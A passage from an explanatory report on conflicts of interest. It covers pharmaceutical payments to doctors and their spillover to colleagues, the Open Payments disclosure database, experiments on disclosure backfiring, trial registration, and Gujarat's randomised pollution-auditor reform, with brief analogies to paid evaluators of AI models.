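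Donohue and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a health system persuaded one more doctor to adopt the blood-clot drug. A doctor in the top tenth for number of colleagues would lead 4.81 others to adopt it, while a doctor in the bottom tenth would lead only 0.16. Choosing one of the heaviest prescribers instead would lead 2.64 others to adopt it. The researchers had campaigns for good treatments in mind, but a drug company could use the same calculation to decide which doctors to pay.

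### What happens when a company pays a doctor with many colleagues

Agha and Zeltzer tested that directly, using three new anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots): Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto. Companies paid doctors $103 million in connection with these drugs from 2014 to 2016. About two-thirds of the money went to speaking and consulting fees, which fewer than 1% of doctors received.

Agha and Zeltzer matched the federal payment records to prescriptions for a 40% sample of Medicare drug-plan patients. They used a third set of records to identify doctors who treated the same people, and counted two doctors as colleagues if they shared at least 11 Medicare patients in 2013, before the study period began. In an earlier survey, 82% of pairs of doctors with nine or more shared patients said they referred patients to each other or gave each other advice. The final sample contained 166,420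 heart specialists and primary care doctors.

The doctors who received fees had an average of 62 colleagues, compared with 17 for doctors who received nothing. Four-fifths of the paid doctors were heart specialists. Companies appear to have sought out well-connected doctors, although a doctor with a busy practice also shares patients with more colleagues.

Like Carey and colleagues, Agha and Zeltzer compared doctors' prescribing before and after a payment, but they also did this for doctors whose colleague was paid to speak for a company. The company chose the speakers but not their colleagues, so the date of a fee is less likely to coincide with a change in the colleagues' opinions.

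Each quarter with a fee raised the recipient's prescribing of the drug by 6% and each colleague's by about 2%. Scaled up to all American patients, that is about 2 extra patients a quarter for the recipient and a tenth of a patient for each colleague, or between 6 and 7 patients across 62 colleagues. Agha and Zeltzer roughly compared fees of $3,000 with extra quarterly revenue of $1,600 from the recipient's own patients and $5,300 from the colleagues' patients. The extra revenue exceeds the fees only when the colleagues' patients are included.

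Agha and Zeltzer estimate that without payments of any kind, annual sales of the new anticoagulants would have been $6.2 billion at the end of 2016 instead of $7.6 billion. They attribute $387 million of the difference, about a quarter, to paid doctors' colleagues. If colleagues also account for a quarter of the added prescriptions, they write about one extra prescription for every three that paid doctors write.

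That ratio greatly understates the effect of speaking fees because it also includes meals. Companies bought about 60 meals for every fee they paid, and the meals raised prescribing by the doctors who ate them but had no measurable effect on their colleagues. For fees alone, the colleagues' combined increase in prescribing was about 3.3 times the recipient's.

| Payments counted | Extra prescriptions by paid doctors | Extra prescriptions by their colleagues |
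|---|---|---|
| All payments, including meals | 12 | about 4 |
| Speaking and consulting fees only | 12 | about 40 |

The estimate of 40 prescriptions is rough. Even if the effect on the recipient were known exactly, the margin of error for the effect on each colleague would allow anything from about 16 to 64. Doctors with a paid colleague also accepted meals from the company themselves, for a given drug in an average of two quarters out of twelve, twice as many as other doctors. Agha and Zeltzer accounted for those meals separately, so the 40 prescriptions are in addition to any effect of the meals.

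### Copying, renewing or learning

Some of the increase among colleagues may come from family doctors renewing prescriptions that a paid heart specialist started, but renewals can't explain all of it. The number of new patients, meaning those who had taken no anticoagulant in the previous year, rose by about 2.4%, slightly more than prescribing overall. New patients accounted for only about a tenth of the increase, and renewals and switches from other anticoagulants made up the rest. But new patients are always a small part of the total, because people take these drugs for a long time.

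Agha and Zeltzer think that doctors learn partly by seeing what their colleagues prescribe. A paid speaker's effect on colleagues was more than three times as large when they shared many patients as when they shared fewer. Among doctors who shared patients, being in the same practice made no detectable difference, although it should give a speaker more chances to recommend the drug in conversation. But if doctors only imitated prescriptions, meals given to doctors should also have had a small effect on their colleagues, and the study found no sign of one. Perhaps speakers also argue for the drug, or perhaps doctors follow heart specialists' prescribing more closely than that of the family doctors who eat most of the meals.

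The weakest point in the design is that prescribing was already rising among both the paid doctors and their colleagues before the fees began. Agha and Zeltzer extended the earlier trend in a straight line and counted only the growth above it. This method overstates the effect of the fees if the colleagues' prescribing was about to speed up anyway, and understates it if their prescribing was about to level off, as the use of a new drug eventually does. The result still held when they allowed for local events such as conferences and advertising campaigns, and when they compared paid doctors and their colleagues with similar unpaid doctors and their colleagues.

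An experiment in which randomly chosen opinion leaders were paid would be more convincing, but no company has an obvious reason to run one in public. Agha and Zeltzer cite a randomised trial of warning letters to doctors who overprescribed an antipsychotic. They infer from it that colleagues' influence may do less to curb risky prescribing than to spread new drugs. So an estimate of that influence from a sales campaign for anticoagulants may not apply to warnings or to other products.

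Copying an opinion leader can help patients if the leader is right. About half of the patients who should get an anticoagulant for an irregular heartbeat, according to guidelines, don't get one, so some of the added prescriptions may have prevented strokes. But Agha and Zeltzer found no evidence that payments brought prescribing closer to the guidelines. Meals raised anticoagulant use by 1.7% both among patients at high risk of bleeding, the main danger of these drugs, and among those at lower risk. The estimates for colleagues of paid speakers were too imprecise to show whether patients at high risk of bleeding received more anticoagulants, so they provide no evidence that the speakers taught their colleagues which patients to treat.

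### What a register of payments leaves out

A register that lists only the person paid will miss most of a speaking fee's effect. In Agha and Zeltzer's sample, 972 doctors received a fee for at least one of the three drugs, while 41,423 had a colleague who did. A patient who looks up one of those 41,423 doctors may find a few company-paid meals, or nothing, and conclude that the company did not influence the prescription. A register of AI companies' payments to creators would have the same gap if unpaid reviewers repeat what the paid ones say.

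Studies that compare paid doctors with unpaid ones use the unpaid group to estimate how doctors would prescribe if no one were paid. If some of the unpaid doctors are following paid colleagues, their prescribing has risen too, and the comparison underestimates the effect of payments.

A government could link payment records to records of shared patients, as Agha and Zeltzer did, and publish how many colleagues each paid doctor has. That would help researchers and hospitals see where a company's money reaches. It would help patients less, because many doctors have a paid colleague and the average effect of one fee on one colleague is only about 2%. A speaker can also disclose the fee at the start of a talk, but a family doctor who sees only the speaker's prescription in a patient's file would miss the disclosure.

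## Making payments to doctors public

Much of the evidence on lunches and speaking fees comes from Open Payments, a database created under the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010. The act requires companies to report what they pay doctors to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. Supporters hoped that patients would take a doctor's payments into account, and that doctors would turn down payments they did not want patients to see. There is some evidence that doctors turned down some payments, but very little evidence that patients noticed the disclosures.

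### What companies must report

Makers of drugs and medical devices, and the group purchasing organisations that negotiate prices for hospitals, must report what they give to doctors, teaching hospitals, physician assistants and several kinds of specialist nurse. CMS's *Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) notes that the rules leave out medical residents and a company's own employees. Companies must also report the stakes that doctors and their close relatives hold in them.

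For 2026, a company must report any single item worth $13.82 or more, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. It must report smaller items too once a person's total for the year passes $138.13. The low threshold makes sense, since Carey and colleagues found that payments of $20 or less raised drug spending about as much as larger ones. But companies need not report free drug samples, according to Psychiatric News. In a survey from 2017 and 2018, just under 60% of primary care practices kept a cupboard of them.

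Companies send CMS their records for each calendar year by the end of March. Doctors then have 45 days to check the entries under their names and dispute any mistakes, and CMS publishes the data by June 30. CMS's *What is the Open Payments Program?* explains that the agency does not mediate these disputes or comment on which payments might be conflicts of interest. The 2026 release, which covers 2025, contains 17.07 million records totaling $14.67 billion. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* divides the total as follows.

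| Category | What it covers | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General payments | Meals, gifts, travel, speaking and consulting fees | $3.92 billion |
| Research payments | Anything paid under a research agreement | $9.50 billion |
| Ownership | Stakes held by doctors and their close relatives | $1.25 billion |

Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025. What does that mean?* calls the total a record, but much of it is not income for doctors. The ownership figure is the market value of the stakes, not money transferred that year. Research payments can include the cost of running a trial, and Han (2026) complains in *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators* that companies do not have to separate that cost from the doctor's own pay. General payments come closest to what the studies of prescribing measured.

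### Fewer lunches, much the same money

General payments grew 26%, from $3.12 billion in 2018 to $3.92 billion in 2025. CMS raised its reporting thresholds by 28% over the same years to keep up with consumer prices, so spending hardly changed after inflation, even though companies began reporting payments to nurses and physician assistants in 2021. These totals cannot show what companies would have spent if the payments had stayed secret.

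To estimate that, researchers need payment records from before the federal law, and few exist. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, used payments that four large companies had disclosed under legal settlements. They compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with neighbouring states where disclosure was new. After the federal law took effect, the number of doctors accepting meals fell by almost 900 a year more in the average neighbouring state than in Massachusetts. The comparison with Minnesota gave a similar figure. Travel payments showed no clear change.

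Each of these comparisons uses 16 yearly figures, only four of them from before the law. The study also left out speaking and consulting fees, because the older records did not define them consistently. If companies moved money from lunches into fees, its data would show the drop in lunches but not the rise in fees.

*From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025), a later paper from the same team, found that travel payments in Maryland fell 44% relative to those in Massachusetts after the federal law came in. The researchers credit the Massachusetts disclosure law with a 44% decline in travel payments, reasoning that Massachusetts had less left to cut because its own law had already worked. This estimate may be fragile, since it uses only two states and four years, and the 2024 comparison of Massachusetts with its neighbours found no such difference.

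*The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) found no significant average change in payments. Payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily, and popular doctors kept receiving high speaking and consulting fees. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* (Rhee, Stanic and Ross, 2020) compared other surgeons with hip and knee surgeons, whose payments had already been made public by a 2007 legal settlement. Between 2014 and 2017, the other surgeons received 9% more payments relative to that group, but the typical value of what they received fell by 8.9%. Reporting had begun in August 2013, so the study could not capture surgeons' first reaction.

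The joint effect seems to be that fewer doctors take money, while the best-paid keep theirs. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) cites an analysis of 2014 to 2018 in which the share of doctors accepting payments fell in every specialty, but the total value held steady outside primary care. Doctors who received more than $50,000 a year continued to get as much or more. This is discouraging because it suggests that disclosure may have the least effect on large speaking fees, which also influence a doctor's colleagues.

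### Did doctors prescribe differently?

Several states passed disclosure laws before Congress did. Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2012) studied prescriptions for statins and a common type of antidepressant in Maine and West Virginia, whose laws dated from 2004. Medical Economics reports that the share of statin prescriptions in Maine that were for brand-name drugs fell by 0.8 percentage points compared with New Hampshire and by 5.3 points compared with Rhode Island. The researchers found little or no effect in West Virginia. Pham-Kanter called the overall effect "negligible to small". The gap between the two Maine figures suggests that the result depended about as much on the choice of comparison state as on the law.

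These laws were a poor test of the effects of publicity, however. Reuters' *Do doctor-payment sunshine laws work?* (2012) notes that companies in both states reported to state agencies and not to the general public. A doctor in Maine therefore had little reason to worry that a patient would find out about a lunch paid for by a company.

Massachusetts went much further in 2009. It put individual payments of $50 or more into a searchable public database and threatened companies with fines of up to $5,000 per violation. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors in counties along the state's border with doctors just across it. Prescriptions in Massachusetts fell for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics, the three classes of drug studied.

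Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, followed 5,730 doctors in five states over four years and also found that Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs. The decline came mainly from doctors who had prescribed many of them before the law, and it was largest for drugs with big sales forces. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, the decline was about 4%. Generic prescriptions did not rise by as much, so some patients apparently went without a drug they would otherwise have been prescribed. The prescription counts cannot show whether those patients needed the drug, and so whether going without it was good for them.

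Chao and Larkin detected the change before Massachusetts had released any data, so patients cannot have caused it by reading the database. They suggest that some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid looking biased. That is plausible, but the same law also banned some gifts, restricted meals, and required companies to train their staff and audit their own compliance. The limits on gifts and meals would have reduced contact between doctors and sales staff before the first data came out, even if no doctor worried about looking biased. The Massachusetts studies measure the combined effect of the law's provisions, so they don't show how much of the decline would have come from publicity alone.

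Doctors who accepted the most money after the law did not significantly change what they prescribed. Chao and Larkin take this as a sign that disclosure does not influence such doctors and that only a ban might. But the choice of group partly explains the result, because a doctor who responded to the law by refusing payments would no longer be in it. Even so, these doctors still prescribed much as before under one of the strictest disclosure laws in the country.

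The law also had more effect on older drugs than on those that had been on sale for a year or less. If lunches mainly taught doctors about new treatments, new drugs should have lost the most when the lunches stopped.

The federal law requires disclosure without banning gifts, so it is a cleaner test of disclosure itself. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* compared nurse practitioners, physician assistants and clinical nurse specialists, who were added in 2021, with doctors, whose payments were already public. The sample contained more than 1.2 million prescribers. After the change, the generic share of the newly covered groups' prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to the doctors', or about two more generics in every thousand prescriptions. The researchers consider this probably too small to matter clinically. Generics already made up about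 85% of prescriptions, and the researchers had to correct for slightly different trends between the groups before the change.

Nobody has shown that Open Payments has had a large national effect on how doctors prescribe. But the study of nurses and assistants cites earlier work linking the 2013 law to fewer brand-name prescriptions for certain drugs in certain areas, so Lexchin's conclusion that there is no evidence of change is a little too strong.

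### What patients found out

To protect themselves with Open Payments, patients have to know that it exists, look up their doctor, and work out how a payment such as a $17 lunch affects what the doctor prescribes. Most never look up their doctor. Cheng and colleagues describe a widespread consensus that the law has attracted little public attention. Kanter and colleagues (2019) surveyed Americans before and after the first release of data and found that more people knew the information was public, but the share who knew whether their own doctor had taken payments did not increase.

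Patients who do look will find amounts, dates and company names. The American Medical Association stresses that a payment does not necessarily mean undue influence, and patients still can't tell whether the advice is wrong, which is the problem Dana raised. CMS has run focus groups with patients and added background information to the search page, which may help people understand the data. California's Assembly Bill 1278 requires doctors to tell patients that the database exists.

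Disclosure may have reduced patients' trust in doctors, which few of its supporters wanted. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* used repeated surveys of 1,388 adults and found that public disclosure was associated with lower trust in people's own doctors, whether or not they knew that their doctor had received payments. Trust in the profession as a whole also fell. Some extra caution may be healthy, but trusting every doctor a little less doesn't help patients tell a biased prescription from a sound one, and it also reduces trust in doctors who refuse all payments.

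### How disclosure can make advice worse

Even people who receive a clear disclosure at the right moment may get worse advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this by asking volunteers to estimate how much money was in jars of coins. The volunteers earned more for accurate guesses, but they saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine it closely sent them a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was too high. The researchers disclosed the incentive for high guesses to only some of the guessers.

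Advisers with a reason to push guesses upwards gave higher figures than advisers paid for accuracy. When the researchers disclosed this conflict of interest, these advisers raised their figures further. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than guessers who didn't know about the conflict.

A made-up example shows how a warning can leave someone worse off. Suppose someone has to guess how much money is in a jar that holds $15. An adviser with a secret bonus for high guesses suggests $18, and the guesser, who is a little wary of any advice, settles on $16. When the bonus is public, the adviser suggests $22. The guesser now subtracts $4 instead of $2 and settles on $18, so the error grows from $1 to $3.

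Lexchin describes two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The first is that they expect listeners to discount their advice, so they inflate it in advance. A doctor paid to speak about a new drug, for example, might overstate its benefits. The second is moral licensing, in which people who have done something decent feel entitled to behave a little worse afterwards. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel that listeners have had fair warning and must look after themselves. Listeners may also take the disclosure as a sign of honesty and trust the adviser more, which defeats the purpose of disclosing.

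Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) also found what they called a burden of disclosure. In their experiments, people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. For example, when a doctor mentions receiving a fee for each patient who joins a trial, the patient learns that declining would deprive the doctor of the fee. Declining may also seem to accuse the doctor of recommending the trial for money, which it would not have done before the disclosure.

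The pressure weakened when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. A public database meets the first two conditions quite well, because a patient can consult it at home without the doctor knowing. A doctor's spoken disclosure in the consulting room meets neither, but patients are more likely to notice it.

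These experiments show that disclosure can backfire, but not how often it does in medicine, because they used small sums and advisers who had no career to protect. Disclosure can also fail because speakers rush through it. In research that Lexchin cites, speakers at medical conferences showed the slide listing their ties for a median of two seconds, and fewer than a third discussed it.

### When disclosure improves advice

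Advisers in the coin experiment could not turn down the arrangement that paid them for high guesses. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers turn down a conflict of interest. When advisers knew they would have to disclose a conflict, many avoided having one. They could then truthfully declare that they had nothing to disclose, which people seem to value. Disclosure improved the advice by changing which incentives advisers accepted, so the improvement did not depend on listeners being good at adjusting for bias.

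The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. In later experiments, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias when the setting reminded advisers of a duty to put the people they advised first, as in medicine, and increased it when the setting was plainly commercial.

The field evidence fits this account better than it fits the idea that patients adjust for bias. American doctors lose little by refusing a lunch, and somewhat fewer of them accepted one after the federal law. They lose much more by refusing a large speaking fee, and the doctors who received large fees mostly kept accepting them. In AI, a reviewer can turn down a fee, but an evaluator who turns down access to a developer's model has nothing to evaluate. Disclosing that access may still help readers, but it will not persuade many evaluators to do without it.

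### Who uses the records

Open Payments is most useful to people with the time and skill to analyse millions of records. The studies by Carey and colleagues and by Agha and Zeltzer both depended on its data. Patients who never open the database can still benefit if hospitals or lawmakers act on such findings.

The database also lets outsiders check what doctors declare about their financial conflicts. Lexchin describes a study of 270 American doctors who helped write 20 treatment guidelines published in 2020. Of the doctors, 101 had declared no financial conflicts although industry had paid them. Such checks work only if the register is reasonably complete. In the United Kingdom, where the industry runs the register and doctors can refuse to be named, only about 55% of payments and other benefits appear under an individual's name.

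According to Cheng and colleagues, the Department of Justice has also used Open Payments data in at least three significant cases. In one, the device maker Medtronic agreed in 2020 to pay over $9.2 million to settle allegations of improper payments to a neurosurgeon in South Dakota. Unlike a patient, the government could investigate what the company had received in return.

CMS mostly has errors corrected instead of punishing them. In the 2025 fiscal year it contacted 1,211 companies about their reporting, and the main efforts led to corrections or updates in 2,170 records. It completed four audits, three of which found little or nothing wrong, and had yet to decide what to do about the fourth. It sent nine letters warning of possible fines but imposed no fines. Any fines would have been for late, missing or inaccurate reports, because the Sunshine Act only requires companies to report their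 payments correctly.

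## Bans, trial registration and randomly assigned auditors

Firewall rules go further than disclosure laws, and researchers have measured the effects of a few such rules. Some hospitals restricted visits from sales staff, some medical schools banned gifts, and medical researchers had to state in advance, in a public registry, which result would count as success. The strongest evidence comes from an Indian state where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Some factories, selected at random, then had to stop choosing and paying them.

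### Keeping sales staff out of hospitals

According to Lexchin, the University of California, Davis forbids its medical staff to accept anything from drug salespeople, including samples, pens, mugs and meals. Larkin and colleagues (2017) tested how rules of this kind affect prescribing at academic medical centres, the hospitals attached to medical schools. They compared changes in prescribing after a centre restricted sales visits with changes among similar doctors elsewhere. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a 2026 review, reports that the restrictions significantly reduced prescribing of the branded drugs that sales staff promoted.

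The review calls this a direct causal link, which is a little too strong, because a hospital may have made other changes at about the same time, such as steering its doctors towards generics.

Larkin and colleagues found clearer changes at centres with strict policies than at centres with loose ones. One reason may be that a loose policy can ban free lunches from sales representatives but still allow their visits. Some doctors may also not know the rules. Lexchin cites interviews with clinical researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, in which fewer than half could describe their institution's policy on conflicts of interest. But centres that wrote strict policies were probably already more worried about marketing, which may explain some of the difference.

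A study of 65,131 doctors, which Medlinskiene and colleagues include in their review, also found that limits on sales access affected how doctors adopted a new diabetes drug, sitagliptin. The drug company AstraZeneca funded the study and employed two of its authors, so the industry's critics are not alone in thinking that sales visits matter. Whether patients are better off without the visits depends on the drug, as the statin research showed.

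### Gift bans at medical schools

King and colleagues (2013) studied whether gift bans at medical schools affect what graduates later prescribe. They compared doctors who had studied under a ban with earlier graduates of the same schools and with doctors from other schools. The study covered 8,602 doctors and three new drugs. Doctors who had trained under a ban were less likely to prescribe two of the drugs, but there was no clear difference for the third. The ban may have had no effect on prescriptions of the third drug, or too few doctors may have prescribed it for an effect to show.

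It is surprising that the effect lasts beyond graduation, because Carey and colleagues found that the effect of company payments on patient numbers wore off after about nine months. Students under a ban may have learned that doctors don't take gifts, and followed that norm after they graduated. This would fit Sah's finding that professional norms change how people respond to a conflict of interest. Schools that banned gifts early may also have taught their students to be more cautious about new drugs, in which case the ban itself may have had a smaller effect than it seems.

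### Naming the outcome in advance

Keeping sales staff away from doctors doesn't change the studies that doctors read. Researchers who run a trial can often choose which of its results to present as the main one. A large heart trial may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and much else. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly beneficial on any one measure. With 20 independent measures, it has about a 40% chance of looking beneficial on at least one. If the researchers have to name a single measure beforehand, the chance stays at 2.5%.

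A 1997 American law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry in which researchers state a trial's main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

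The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later trials' other outcomes. In 12 of the 25 trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome that was not the main one. If the researchers had been free to present those results as the main finding, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, close to the 57% of the earlier period. This is an upper limit, because many researchers would have reported their planned outcome even without a registry.

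Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. A shortage of promising new drugs is also unlikely to explain it, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied. But Kaplan and Irvin accept that improvements in ordinary heart care made it harder for any added treatment to show a benefit. NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

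Their tables can also be used to check whether the choice of outcomes or treatments explains the decline. Ten of the 17 early successes were on stand-in measures such as weight, blood pressure or the condition of an artery, which are easier to change than the death rate. But among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a stroke, the share showing a benefit still fell, from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Seven of the later trials tested hormones or antioxidant vitamins, and none found a benefit. Without those seven, still only 2 of the 18 remaining later trials found a benefit.

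Registration coincided exactly with everything else that changed around 2000, so no comparison within these 55 trials can separate their effects. Twelve of the later trials began before the 1997 law, so their researchers registered them partway through. Registration could have limited what those researchers reported, but not how they first designed the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop. It probably explains part of it, but it is hard to say how much.

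Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, and almost all of those trials failed to show a benefit. Company support evidently does not guarantee a favourable result when researchers must name the outcome in advance and a government agency oversees the work.

### Auditors whom the factories paid

Trial registration does not affect who chooses the researchers. A reform in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, stopped factories from choosing their own auditors.

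In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to get an independent audit every year. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The court had added safeguards that look reasonable on paper, such as barring audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

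Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review.

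*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants were under an alternative system, while the other 240 stayed under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. Every auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Proposals for pooled funding of AI evaluators have a similar aim. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.

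In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. They scored each auditor on the average difference between the auditor's readings and the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

### What the re-checks found

At the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have been making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

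The table combines the results for all air and water pollutants. The last row is calculated from the first two, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, so the true figures could be lower.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Excess of passing readings in the audits | 29 points | 5 points |
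| Chance that a passing reading was correct | at most 66% | at most 92% |

False passes fell by about 80%, but for suspended particles, 39% of the auditors' readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Comparing each firm's reports under the two systems separates influence from selection, because any difference can't come from the new system having attracted more honest firms. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports directly with the re-checks, the difference was in the same direction, but they had too few re-checks to be confident of it.

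About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, obscures this difference by giving a single figure, a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11.

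Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is probably because honest audits gave plants a reason to clean up only where the regulator was likely to act on the results. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the time it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off. For plants slightly over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

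Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, including how much a unit of pollution harms people's health.

### Which part made the difference

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, re-checks and, later, pay for accuracy as a package, because there were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, lenient auditors will get more work. If auditors are assigned but nobody re-checks their readings, a plant can bribe the assigned auditor. With re-checks alone, auditors still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, and an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements may still skip them.

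There is some evidence about individual parts of the new system, though none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell gradually during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. That suggests the bonus made auditors more honest. But the researchers had also just shown auditors how they would have scored in the first year, and learning that their accuracy was being measured may also have had an effect. Re-checks seem to have mattered too, since auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a recent surprise re-check of one of their clients.

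Higher fees alone probably explain little. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees higher than the old one, but an auditor who had been skipping the measurements had to spend about 26,000 more to take them properly. Without re-checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

The experiment therefore gives little support for copying only half of the reform, with a fund that pays evaluators but lets the company keep choosing them.

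### What became of the reform

The regulator adopted much of the new system across Gujarat in 2015. J-PAL reports that the regulator's software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials choose them, and that plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study, adds that academic auditors re-checked the audits under the new rules. In J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, Duflo welcomed the adoption of "key components" of the system. Neither organisation mentions extra pay for accuracy in its account of the new rules.

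Random assignment lasted for at least several years. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) records that in April 2020 the regulator still planned to assign the coming year's auditors at random. It is less clear whether the reports stayed accurate. *Other important issues* (2022), a chapter by India's national auditor, the CAG, examined reports on 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. It found that the air samples taken by the plants' auditors did not match the regulator's inspection reports or the data from continuous monitors. Only six of the reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those did so incorrectly.

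These mismatches don't prove that false reporting had returned. Pollution varies from day to day, and the units included power stations and refineries, while the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants. But the regulator had not published the audit reports, so outsiders could not check them. The state also abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018, which probably made it harder for the regulator to follow up on what auditors found.

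India, where the experiment took place, introduced national audit rules in 2025. They prohibit auditors from having financial or other ties to the plants they audit, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* adds that the rules ban gifts and assign projects at random. However, Mongabay India reports that plants can still hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave the method of payment to later government guidelines.

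### Credit ratings, where the borrower still pays

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and many investors and regulators rely on those judgments. Usually the issuer, the company or fund that sells the debt, picks the agency and pays for the rating. An agency that is too strict may lose the issuer's next deal to a rival, much as a strict auditor in Gujarat would have lost a client.

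Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 suggesting that a rating agency's business interests affect its ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency, a business-oriented team that rated complicated bundles of debt and a surveillance team that monitored the bundles. The surveillance team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The agencies may also have had different information about the companies, but that would not obviously explain why the gap grew with the business at stake.

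The financial crisis of 2008 exposed these problems, but the reforms still let issuers choose and pay their rating agencies. That year New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. An agency could then give a bad rating without losing its fee for that deal, but it could still lose the issuer's next deal. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, restricted the other services that agencies could sell to companies they rated. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

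They acknowledge that Gujarat's system would need changes elsewhere. A financial auditor has to spend time learning a client's books, for instance, so assignments may need to last longer than a year. Bond ratings are also much harder to re-check than pollution readings. A college can measure the same chimney ten days later, but a bond may take years to default, and one default doesn't prove that its rating was wrong. Some AI evaluations are easy to re-check, because a second team with access to the same model can rerun a benchmark within days. But a judgment that the model is safe to release may take as long to test as a bond rating.

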